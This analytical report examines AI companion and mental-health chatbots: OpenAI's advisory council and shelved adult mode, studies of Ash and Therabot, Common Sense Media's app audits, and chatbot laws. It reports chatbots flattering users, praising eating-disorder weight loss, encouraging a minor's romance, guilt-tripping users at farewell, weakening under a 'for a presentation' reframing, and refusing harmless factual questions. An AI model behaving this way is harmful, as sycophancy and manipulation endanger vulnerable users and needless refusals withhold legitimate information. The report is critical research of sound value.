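The Journal reported that OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode" in January 2026, and that the members unanimously warned against it. They expected erotic chats to make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and thought minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

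The Decoder says the council voted, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports only that the members were unanimous, so the council may have no formal voting procedure. Having one would make little difference, because OpenAI had not promised to follow the result.

The error rate of OpenAI's age-estimation software supported the warning about minors. At one point, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though many would not have looked for erotica. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, &amp; advisors revolt* (2026) cites an error rate of about 10% from the Financial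 Times, but describes it as the share of all users the software might misclassify. That would include adults mistaken for children, so the two figures may measure different things.

OpenAI did plan some limits. The feature would produce only text, and Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode* reports that ChatGPT would encourage people to seek real-world relationships. The council's worry about dependence was harder to address this way, because users could still find a chatbot that recommends dating more agreeable than the people they date.

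OpenAI delayed the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users". It also cited internal concerns and technical problems, but said the feature was still coming. On 26 March the company put it on hold indefinitely. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before deciding.

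That reason closely resembles the council's objection, so the advice may have had a delayed effect. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Sriram's Reuters report, based on the Financial Times, mentions a wish to focus on core products and concerns among employees and investors. Engineers had also found it hard to train the model to write erotica without producing illegal scenarios. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Altman had reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so the disagreement was also about whether the revenue was worth having.

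The order of events suggests that the council had little power by itself. Its members objected in January, but OpenAI carried on. The company shelved the feature only after the technical problems, the investors' doubts and the press coverage had accumulated. The public learned of the warning from a newspaper, and the coverage may have given it more influence than it had in the meeting.

As of 6 September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the option to allow it had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

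The council has continued, but it may have shrunk. By June 2026, OpenAI's member page listed six people, without Przybylski or Sara Johansen, the founder of a digital mental health clinic at Stanford. The page still carried its original date and gave no reason for the change. The two may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a new job. But resignation hardly works as a protest if a company can remove members' names from a web page without anyone noticing.

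### Slingshot's board and Character.AI's lab

Slingshot AI announced its Expert and Clinical Advisory Board in *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, a press release that also announced the app's public launch and $93 million in total funding. The six members include Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health; Patrick Kennedy, a former congressman who campaigns on mental health; and Mahmoud Khedr, an advocate with personal experience of mental health problems. The company says the board will "ensure Ash's safety, efficacy, and clinical grounding".

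That is a much stronger claim than OpenAI made for its council, and the release doesn't explain how six advisers could ensure any of it. Slingshot formed the board after 18 months of development and tests with 50,000 users, so the board can't have overseen that work, though some members may have helped informally.

The members would most need to see how Slingshot trains Ash. The company contrasts its app with general-purpose assistants "designed to tell users what they want to hear". It also says Ash improves through reinforcement learning on immediate and longer-term signals from conversations. If the board knew which signals Slingshot uses and how much weight it gives each one, it could judge whether the contrast is justified. Slingshot doesn't say in the release whether the members know this.

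In October 2025, Character.AI, the largest companion app in the earlier audits, said it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s. It also promised to found and fund the AI Safety Lab, an independent non-profit that would research safety techniques for AI entertainment. The lab would be a research organisation rather than a clinical board, so it may never have been meant to review Character.AI's own decisions.

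| Feature | OpenAI's council | Slingshot's board | Character.AI's lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the members | OpenAI | Slingshot AI | Not stated |
| Who pays | Not stated | Not stated | Character.AI funds the lab |
| What data they see | Meetings with product teams; access to user data not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can they delay a release? | No; OpenAI keeps the decision | Not stated | Not stated |
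| May they publish dissent? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Must the company answer them? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

("Not stated" means that the company's announcements do not cover the point. Private contracts may.)

OpenAI has the only "no" in the table because it stated more clearly than the other companies who makes the decisions. A company that publishes nothing about its board's powers can therefore look better than one that says its board has none.

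### Would a veto help?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release over safety concerns, a power the company's well-being council lacks. In September 2024, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*) and gave it this authority. The committee's members sit on OpenAI's board of directors, so they have legal duties and a formal place in the company. The well-being council's members are outside advisers with other jobs.

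There are decent reasons not to give advisory board members a veto. They meet occasionally, they may not understand the engineering, and they might refuse to serve if they could be sued for a decision. A veto could also lead a company to choose its members more cautiously, in which case Cerioli and Mohr might not have been invited. OpenAI was free to appoint people who would tell it something unwelcome because it didn't have to follow their advice.

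Advisers to a public body often have no veto either. At the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, physicians and other experts review proposals to try out AI in health care, but a state office decides whether each pilot goes ahead. Unlike a company, the office doesn't earn money from approving them. When a company makes the final decision, its advisers have a greater need for a way to be heard outside it.

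A right to delay a release for a few weeks, or to publish a dissent afterwards, would be a compromise. Either would have been useful at the time of the January warning, when eight people with different views of technology had reached the same conclusion about a product not yet on sale, and potential users had no way of knowing about it.

### Borrowed credibility

Critics think these boards are mainly useful for publicity. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accuses OpenAI of offering "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety" and argues that a safer chatbot would be less sycophantic, and therefore much less profitable. The article doesn't prove that OpenAI's council is one of these gestures, but companies and investors have used advisers' names to vouch for products.

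Radical Ventures, which co-led an investment in Slingshot AI, says the clinical board is "ensuring clinical rigor matches technical innovation" and supports this by naming Insel and Kennedy. In Slingshot's release, Insel praises Ash as "trained to deliver high-quality, evidence-based therapy". The public can't tell from this whether Insel had seen trial results or been paid for the advice. Similarly, Spring Health describes its safety test as joint work with its "Expert Council", but its own staff wrote the paper.

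OpenAI also quotes its advisers. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), De Choudhury calls a new safety feature "a step forward to human empowerment". OpenAI identifies her there as a council member, so readers can take her role into account. An adviser's role would have been harder to take into account at an OpenAI event on teenagers and AI in October 2026, where OpenAI's chief of global affairs moderated the panel. In Langreo's report on the event, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (2026), a photo caption identifies Cerioli only as chief scientist of her non-profit.

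The same panel included Arthur Evans, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association. Five months earlier, OpenAI had quoted him in its announcement of Trusted Contact, a feature it developed with the association's help. This is not improper, and psychologists can hardly influence a product without talking to its maker. But the association has also called for independent audits of chatbots, and its working relationship with OpenAI gives it something to lose if it criticises the company harshly.

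No company in these cases has published a list of what its advisers asked for and didn't get. Apart from the occasional newspaper story, the public therefore sees the advisers mostly when they approve of something.

### Advice that reached the product

Private advice has also changed what OpenAI built. When the company developed parental controls for ChatGPT, it consulted individual experts who later joined the council. It asked them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their child seemed to be in distress. It says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages to parents.

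The clearest example comes from clinicians outside the council. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards professional care. The company says this led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI defined that behaviour and measured the change itself, so the figures could overstate the improvement. Still, the work changed how the model replies to people, which quoting a famous psychiatrist cannot do.

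The council also had a part in Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI released in May. An adult user can name a friend or relative, and ChatGPT alerts that person if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff check each case first, and the alert doesn't include the conversation. In February, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working closely with council members on the feature. It doesn't specify which parts came from the council, whose contribution could have been anything from the basic idea to a few comments on a draft.

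Good advice can also fail to take effect in the product. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. The experts had helped OpenAI write considerate messages, but these can't help parents who never receive them. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play in the same tests.

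OpenAI's own employees have had similar trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI's study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, the company's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the idea months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. Part-time advisers without formal powers probably can't do much better than staff who had direct access to the data.

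There is therefore evidence for both readings, and Trusted Contact can support both. The council may have improved the feature, and De Choudhury's praise certainly helped to promote it. In the successful cases, OpenAI already wanted to do something about distress and needed help to do it well. Adult mode was different because the advisers wanted the company to give up a product, and their advice alone didn't stop it.

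None of these cases shows advisers making a chatbot less flattering in everyday conversation. The rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) come closest, since they bar the chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. They fit Cerioli's concerns, but OpenAI credits only "guidance from experts" and doesn't mention the council.

Sycophancy is also harder for a board to catch than erotica. Adult mode had a name and a launch date, so OpenAI could put it on the agenda. A new reward signal is one technical change among many, and a psychologist who doesn't know to ask about it may never hear of it. A company that wanted its board's help could show members the A/B results for every major update, including any sign that users returned more often because the chatbot agreed with them more. It could publish the board's advice and its own reply a few months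 after release, when rivals would gain little from reading them.

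## Are apps built for mental health safer, and who produced the evidence?

In the main outside test, one of the most popular wellness apps often failed to disagree with simulated teenagers when they needed it to. Users might expect a wellness app to do this, because it has a narrower job than ChatGPT and its maker may have trained it on therapy sessions. Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that make these apps.

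### Five apps and simulated teenagers

The outside assessment is Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), conducted with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Between January and April 2026, five researchers and evaluators had over 3,100 exchanges with five apps. Anyone could download Wysa, Youper and Earkick, while schools provide Alongside and Sonar to students. The researchers used test accounts for users aged 8 to 15 and acted out 13 conditions and problems, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. In some conversations they disclosed a problem outright, and in others they let it emerge gradually or retracted what they had said. Psychiatrists at the Brainstorm Lab reviewed all the transcripts.

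| App | Who talks to the young person | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wysa | A chatbot | Unacceptable |
| Alongside | A chatbot that alerts school staff | Low |
| Sonar | Human coaches, with suggestions from AI | Minimal |

The consumer apps failed most consistently at connecting warning signs. A tester gave Wysa a series of signs of an eating disorder, and Wysa praised the weight loss and asked how to "keep that positive momentum going". When another simulated user described seeing the future, a possible sign of psychosis, Wysa called it "a fantastic source of inspiration and creativity". These replies are sycophantic as well as clinically wrong, because Wysa echoed the user's enthusiasm.

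Wysa's crisis procedure was also too easy to exit. A user who had expressed suicidal intent could choose "You misunderstood", and the conversation moved on without another question. Wysa lost a safety plan that a tester had made earlier the same day. It also answered a minor's romantic messages with "Age is just a number", and did not object when the user ended a real relationship to be with Wysa.

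Common Sense Media counts the follow-up questions at the end of Wysa's replies as a way of prolonging conversations. That criticism is less clear-cut, because a good question can be the most useful part of a reply.

The school products did much better in simulated crises. In the Sonar tests, a staff member phoned the young person's emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The Alongside app alerted school staff, and a person followed up with the guardian. The app also closes the chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours, a limit that a company paid per message would be unlikely to set.

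Common Sense Media attributes these results to the people involved, not to better AI. Alongside's software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and Sonar's students never talk to a chatbot. The ratings are therefore good evidence for human follow-up but weak evidence that a chatbot built for mental health is safer by itself. The two safer products are also sold to schools, which fits the idea that how a company earns money affects how it designs its products. Three rated apps are too few to separate that effect from the effect of having staff on call.

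Two of the five apps disappeared from app stores during the assessment. Earkick left Apple's App Store in April, and Youper left both major app stores late that month, shortly after Common Sense Media sent the companies its preliminary findings. Neither company explained why publicly, so the timing may be a coincidence. Common Sense Media published no scores for the two apps but lists both as unacceptable in its advice to families. Anyone who had grown attached to one of these apps lost it without warning or a referral.

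### Wysa's defence and the assessors' interests

Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, objected that the researchers had tested the free adult app, not the version that Wysa sells to schools and similar institutions. In a statement quoted in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026), she described the app as a self-help tool, not a crisis service. She added that the company had fixed the fault with safety plans but "strongly" rejected any description of Wysa as unsafe.

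Her objection would be stronger if the app were closed to children. Wysa's terms allow users from age 13, the App Store rates it suitable from age 9, and the app doesn't ask users their age. But she is right that the assessment is about teenagers, so it can't show how Wysa responds to a 40-year-old with work stress, for whom a breathing exercise may be a good suggestion.

The assessment has other limits. The researchers used one account per app, except on Alongside, where they used three, and Common Sense Media gives examples of failures without saying how often each occurred. It found similar problems in general-purpose chatbots, which it tested separately in 2025, but it did not compare the two kinds of product directly, and developers have since released new models.

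Common Sense Media also has ties to companies that compete with Wysa. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024 (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024). Two years later, the two organisations merged their rival California ballot initiatives on children's use of AI into one proposal (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense Media also lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute, which published the Wysa assessment. The institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to CNN. Common Sense Media says that funders have no say in the institute's research.

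A company that makes a general-purpose chatbot gains a little when a wellness app gets a terrible rating, but the funders' own products haven't done well either. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that ChatGPT-5 was rated "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". Common Sense Media rated both unacceptable for teenagers' mental health support.

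Nina Vasan, who heads the Brainstorm Lab, sits on the safety council of Spring Health, which sells care from human therapists. This is also a potential conflict of interest, because the assessment strongly favours products with humans involved. There is no sign that any of these interests changed the ratings, and readers can judge many of the failures for themselves from the published screenshots.

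### When reassurance makes someone worse

A chatbot can please a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and harm her with the same reply. Suppose a student with OCD can't stop worrying that she left the stove on, and her anxiety is 8 out of 10. She asks a chatbot, which reminds her that she checked the stove twice before she left. Her anxiety drops to 3. But she has learned that asking eases her fear, so when the doubt returns an hour later, she asks again.

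In the standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, the patient instead leaves the question unanswered and waits for the anxiety to fade by itself. A chatbot that followed this approach might say, "You've asked me that a few times today. What would happen if we left it this time?" She would probably like that reply much less.

If she asks 20 times a day, the company sees 20 short conversations that each ended with a relieved customer. Approval, messages and return visits go up as her illness gets worse. The chatbot hasn't said anything false, so a test that checks only for agreement with false beliefs would miss the problem.

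Common Sense Media argues that the same problem affects other conditions that avoidance prolongs, such as social anxiety. A teenager who complains to a chatbot about a friend feels better and puts off talking to the friend. But reassurance can help someone with generalised anxiety, so an app can't stop offering it altogether. It has to tell these users apart, and Common Sense Media found that only Sonar's human coaches screened effectively for OCD.

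This argument is based on what clinicians know about OCD and its treatment. The researchers used invented patients, so they couldn't observe anyone getting worse. Nobody yet knows how often chatbots have this effect on real users.

### How Ash is supposed to learn to disagree

Slingshot AI presents Ash as an answer to sycophancy. "We don't want to build your best friend or your companion," co-founder Neil Parikh told Tech Brew in *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist*. He said the team had worked hard to make Ash challenge users when the situation calls for it, and that Ash ends a session once it judges that the user has made enough progress.

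To build Ash, Slingshot starts with a general language model and trains it further on mental health material, including over 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts. Clinicians then annotate examples and write replies for the model to imitate. Finally, the company uses reinforcement learning to keep improving Ash from its conversations with users.

The transcripts and the clinicians' examples could plausibly make Ash less agreeable, because good therapists challenge people. But if Slingshot rewards replies that users like immediately, the last stage of training could undo some of what Ash learned from therapists, much as training on approval overrode earlier safety training in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Rewarding lower depression scores two months later might instead make Ash more willing to challenge users. Slingshot says it uses both immediate and longer-term signals.

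### What happened to 305 Ash users

The main study of Ash's benefits is *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Two of its four authors worked at Slingshot, which makes Ash, and the other two were at the University of Washington and New York University. The data came from Slingshot's own monitoring of the app.

The researchers recruited US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The study included people who had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety and completed at least one follow-up survey. It excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Of 1,808 user records, 305 qualified.

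Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell from 15.5 at the start to 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten. Anxiety scores fell from 13.1 to 9.4 over the ten weeks. People also felt less lonely, and they spent time with someone from outside their home 2.1 times a week, up from 1.4. This increase in social contact is encouraging because the main worry about emotional AI is that it replaces other people.

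The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement Ash caused. People often download a mental health app when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. About a quarter of participants were also seeing a therapist, and over a third were taking psychiatric medication. Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement exceeded published rates of spontaneous recovery and placebo effects. But those rates come from studies of other groups of people, and this study left out everyone who quit before the first follow-up, which those studies don't usually do.

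Leaving out people who quit early can inflate a study's result. Suppose 200 people start using an app. Half improve by 6 points and stay. The other half don't improve, and 80 of them quit before answering a second survey. The average improvement across all 200 people is 3 points, but the average among the 120 who remain is 5.

Many of the 305 also stopped answering surveys later, and only 160 counted as completers. The researchers used statistical methods to account for the missing answers, and found that the last recorded scores of completers and the rest did not differ significantly. That is reassuring about the later dropouts, but the comparison doesn't cover people who never answered a follow-up.

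Use of the app fell steadily:

| Period | Users who held a session | Average minutes per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks 1–2 | 97% | 124 |
| Weeks 3–4 | 84% | 72 |
| Weeks 5–6 | 71% | 47 |
| Weeks 7–10 | 43% | 14 |

Falling use was not clearly a good sign, because only 22% of the people who stopped before week six had improved first. Overall, 48% of the 305 people belonged to a group whose symptoms barely changed.

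In the abstract, Hull and colleagues write that engagement "predicted outcomes", but across all users, only the number of days on which people used Ash was significantly linked to lower depression scores. Minutes and words were not. Among those who didn't respond to Ash, more use in a given fortnight went with slightly worse changes in depression. They may have used Ash more because they felt bad, or it may have been the wrong kind of help for them. A company that relied on the abstract and encouraged everyone to use the app more could be giving this group bad advice.

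Users also rated their bond with Ash about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, and those with a stronger bond improved more. Hull and colleagues treat this as a good sign, as therapists usually do. Common Sense Media calls such a bond with an AI a risk to manage, because users may turn down human care or suffer if the app disappears. The bond could help some users and put others at risk.

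*Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025) reported that outside experts considered the study an important step forward but said that it proved nothing and that its safety tests were less comprehensive than Slingshot suggested. ClearHealthCosts (2026) quotes the news site STAT as calling the safety evaluation rudimentary. Even a paid consultant to Slingshot, in The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, told readers to treat the study as an observational one that could show feasibility and correlations.

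Hull and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a control group and call for randomised trials, but the paper's title states as fact that the technology is safe and reduces depression. In slides on the FDA's website, a speaker from Slingshot AI cited the study's findings and disclosed a salary and shares in the company.

### Ash against general-purpose chatbots

Slingshot has also compared Ash with its competitors. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran published safety tests on Ash and six general-purpose models, including three versions of GPT-5. Four of the six authors worked at Slingshot.

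On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the general-purpose models. This is the best evidence that an app built for mental health can be safer. But the researchers tested Ash without its safeguards, and the general-purpose models without any instructions or the extra safeguards of products like ChatGPT. The comparison is fair between models, but it doesn't show which product is safer to use. Ash's rate on self-harm also rose from 0.4% to 10% when the user added "This is for a presentation", close to GPT-5's 13%.

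Part of Ash's advantage may be that it avoids answering. The researchers asked 30 questions about suicide, some of them purely factual, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. On the questions that clinicians considered least risky, the GPT-5 models answered directly every time and Ash about 5% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues concede that Ash's low rate could reflect good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance. Refusing to give a national statistic is cautious, but it doesn't protect users against flattery.

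The researchers also examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Ash's separate warning system had missed 80 conversations that clinicians confirmed involved suicide or self-harm. Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. In one of the other three, the user wrote afterwards that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away, but the researchers rightly counted it as a failure because Ash had provided no crisis resources.

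This is a more serious check than most companies have published, and it covers real users, but it is limited to suicide and self-harm. The same method could show how often Ash took a user's side in an argument, but Stamatis and colleagues didn't look for that.

### Trials with a comparison group

The strongest trial of a therapy chatbot comes from a university. Researchers at Dartmouth built Therabot and randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it or join a waiting list. The Therabot group improved much more, and the difference was still large after eight weeks. According to MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), participants spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, and some messaged it about insomnia in the middle of the night.

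Therabot was a research tool, so its makers didn't depend on subscriptions. But they tested their own invention, and a good result helps a laboratory's reputation and future grants. Therabot's creator, Nicholas Jacobson, later joined Spring Health's council. In a letter published in MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* (2025), a psychologist accused the trial of weak methods and researcher bias.

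A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people who wait know they are getting nothing, while those given the app get attention and a reason to hope. Common Sense Media cites a trial in which users of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, improved more than users of a chatbot designed to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. If that result holds up, much of the benefit may come from regularly putting one's troubles into words.

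Common Sense Media also describes studies of two of the apps it tested:

| Product | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Developer's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 305 adults | None | Depression, anxiety and loneliness fell | Two of four authors; company data |
| Wysa | 68 people with chronic diseases | No treatment | Depression and anxiety fell over four weeks, stress did not | Not stated |
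| Alongside | Middle and high school students | None | Distress fell at one month but not at three | One author appears to be an employee |
| Therabot | 210 adults | Waiting list | Large improvements in symptoms | Developers ran the trial |

Common Sense Media calls the Alongside study independent, but its authors include an E. Friis, and Elsa Friis is Alongside's director of product and clinical care. If they are the same person, the company took part in the study and deserves credit for publishing its largely disappointing results.

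### How much does funding shift results?

The best general estimate of how company funding relates to research findings comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

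If half of independent studies of some product were favourable, about 64% of company-funded ones would be. Roughly one in five of the favourable company-funded results would then not have been favourable under independent funding. This is a reason to discount such a result somewhat, but not to ignore it. The estimate is rough, because companies may choose to test products more likely to work.

The company-funded studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias. Much of the difference may therefore come from choices that those checks don't cover, such as which comparison to use and which results to publish. A chatbot company makes the same kind of choice when it compares its app with a waiting list, or tests whether the app refers users to crisis lines but not whether it flatters them.

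Researchers can favour their own treatment even without a financial interest. Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses of psychotherapy research and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and how well it did in their studies, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in results. This concern applies to Therabot's developers as much as to Slingshot's.

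These estimates suggest that the Ash study's design is a bigger problem than its sponsorship. The study had no control group, so even a university team with no commercial ties could not have said what caused the 305 participants to improve.

### Sycophancy in wellness apps

None of these studies measured how often a wellness app agrees with users when it shouldn't. In *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report*, Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Malinsky that the consumer apps showed "the same sort of sycophancy" as general-purpose chatbots. The transcripts support him, but they are only examples and can't show whether Wysa is more or less sycophantic than ChatGPT.

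Hull and colleagues came closest to a measurement. Before their study, they gave Ash ten prompts about delusions, hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, OCD and mania, and collected 100 replies to each. An AI judge checked the replies against principles such as not reinforcing hallucinations, and 87.7% passed. Ash's safeguards then caught all the failures. The test is relevant to sycophancy, but it used very few prompts, and none resembled an everyday conflict such as a quarrel with a sister.

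The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't analyse what Ash said in its conversations with the 305 users, so their study can't show whether Ash challenged anybody, or whether the people it challenged did better than those it agreed with. Parikh's claim that Ash pushes back still describes only what the company intended.

Slingshot could check the claim with little extra work. Stamatis and colleagues had already collected 100 replies from Ash to each of their questions about suicide, and they could do the same with Cheng and colleagues' Reddit disputes, in which the user was at fault. They would also need disputes in which the user was right, because otherwise a chatbot that disagreed with everybody would get a perfect score. For OCD, they would have to ask for the same reassurance many times and see whether Ash stopped giving it.

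## What can outsiders decide instead of the companies?

Legislators have taken some decisions away from companies, mostly about what a chatbot must disclose and how it must respond when a user mentions suicide. Companies are still almost free to decide how readily a chatbot agrees with an adult. As of August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 chatbot laws signed by governors in 15 US states. It marked only one, Washington's, as covering sycophancy, and that law takes effect on 1 January 2027. More laws are likely, since by November the tracker counted about 126 chatbot bills across 37 states.

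### Notices and crisis plans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, is fairly typical. It requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. The company must also publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break.

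New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), the notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and then every three hours. Dana talks to the hypothetical companion app Hearth for three hours a night and already knows that it is an AI. She would see one notice as she started and another as she went to bed.

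These rules are easy to check, and the penalties are large enough to matter. New York can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. That is about $450,000 a month, compared with the $97,600 a month that a more agreeable chatbot added in the invented example of an advertising-funded business. But that business could show every required notice and still keep the $97,600, because New York's law doesn't limit how agreeable a chatbot can be.

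The crisis rules leave a lot for companies to define. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" without defining what counts as evidence. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, found the same phrase in Oregon's new law, while Washington's requires only "reasonable methods". New York's law requires "reasonable efforts" (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025), and Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that it doesn't define what is reasonable beyond referring users to crisis services.

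Legislators have a good reason to leave such terms open, because a method written into a statute would soon be out of date. But someone else will define them, and a company could plausibly cite its VERA-MH score as evidence that its methods are sound. The rivalry conflict would then affect legal compliance as well as sales, since Spring Health has lobbied for disclosure of such tests and also sells a product that it tests with VERA-MH. A state health department could avoid this by keeping its own list of acceptable methods and updating it each year.

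From July 2027, companies must also tell California how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the software got better at detecting distress, or because it started showing a hotline to people who were joking.

An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, and to conduct regular audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A later version still included third-party audits with a published summary, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has none of these requirements, which were the parts of the bill that dealt with the revenue conflict. Industry groups opposed the bill, but that doesn't prove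 they got these parts removed.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois and Nevada restrict who may offer therapy. Under the Illinois law of August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide or advertise it. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or from programming one to do so. Penalties can reach $15,000.

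Neither law covers self-help products that don't claim to offer therapy. A company couldn't sell Hearth as a therapist in Illinois, but it could sell the same software as a friend, and the therapy law wouldn't stop Hearth from taking Dana's side every evening. These laws do prevent a company from deciding for itself that its chatbot is a competent therapist. Like the FDA's rules, they also give the company a reason to call its product "wellness".

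Utah allows mental health chatbots but limits how they make money. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), companies may not sell users' identifiable health information and must disclose any product advertising during conversations. This reduces the revenue conflict a little. But a company gets a legal defence if it keeps proper documentation and writes a detailed policy on safeguards. This puts the liability conflict into law, because the company helps write the standard that protects it in court.

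### Limits on engagement

Washington's law comes closest to regulating sycophancy. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that companies must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives examples, including building romantic bonds and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. The law also lists excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found simulated loneliness or guilt in many of the farewells they collected.

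The provision on praise has two weaknesses. It covers praise "designed" to have an effect, so a company could argue that its chatbot's flattery was an accident of training. OpenAI, for example, apparently didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people. A chatbot can also be sycophantic without obvious praise, as when it tells a girl whose sister forgot her birthday, "You're right to cut her off."

Oregon's law, which takes effect on the same day, requires companies to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California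 enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

SB 1119 also restores the audit requirement that was dropped from SB 243, though only for children's safety. Companies must assess the risks every year and submit to an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Confidentiality may make companies more open with their auditors, but it also prevents parents from using the results to choose an app.

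The main rule that protects adults is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A companion that pressured a lonely user into ruinous spending might well break this rule, but everyday flattery probably wouldn't. Although affirmation made people less willing to repair a relationship in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a regulator would struggle to show that a particular reply caused significant harm. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to amend and simplify parts of the Act (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026).

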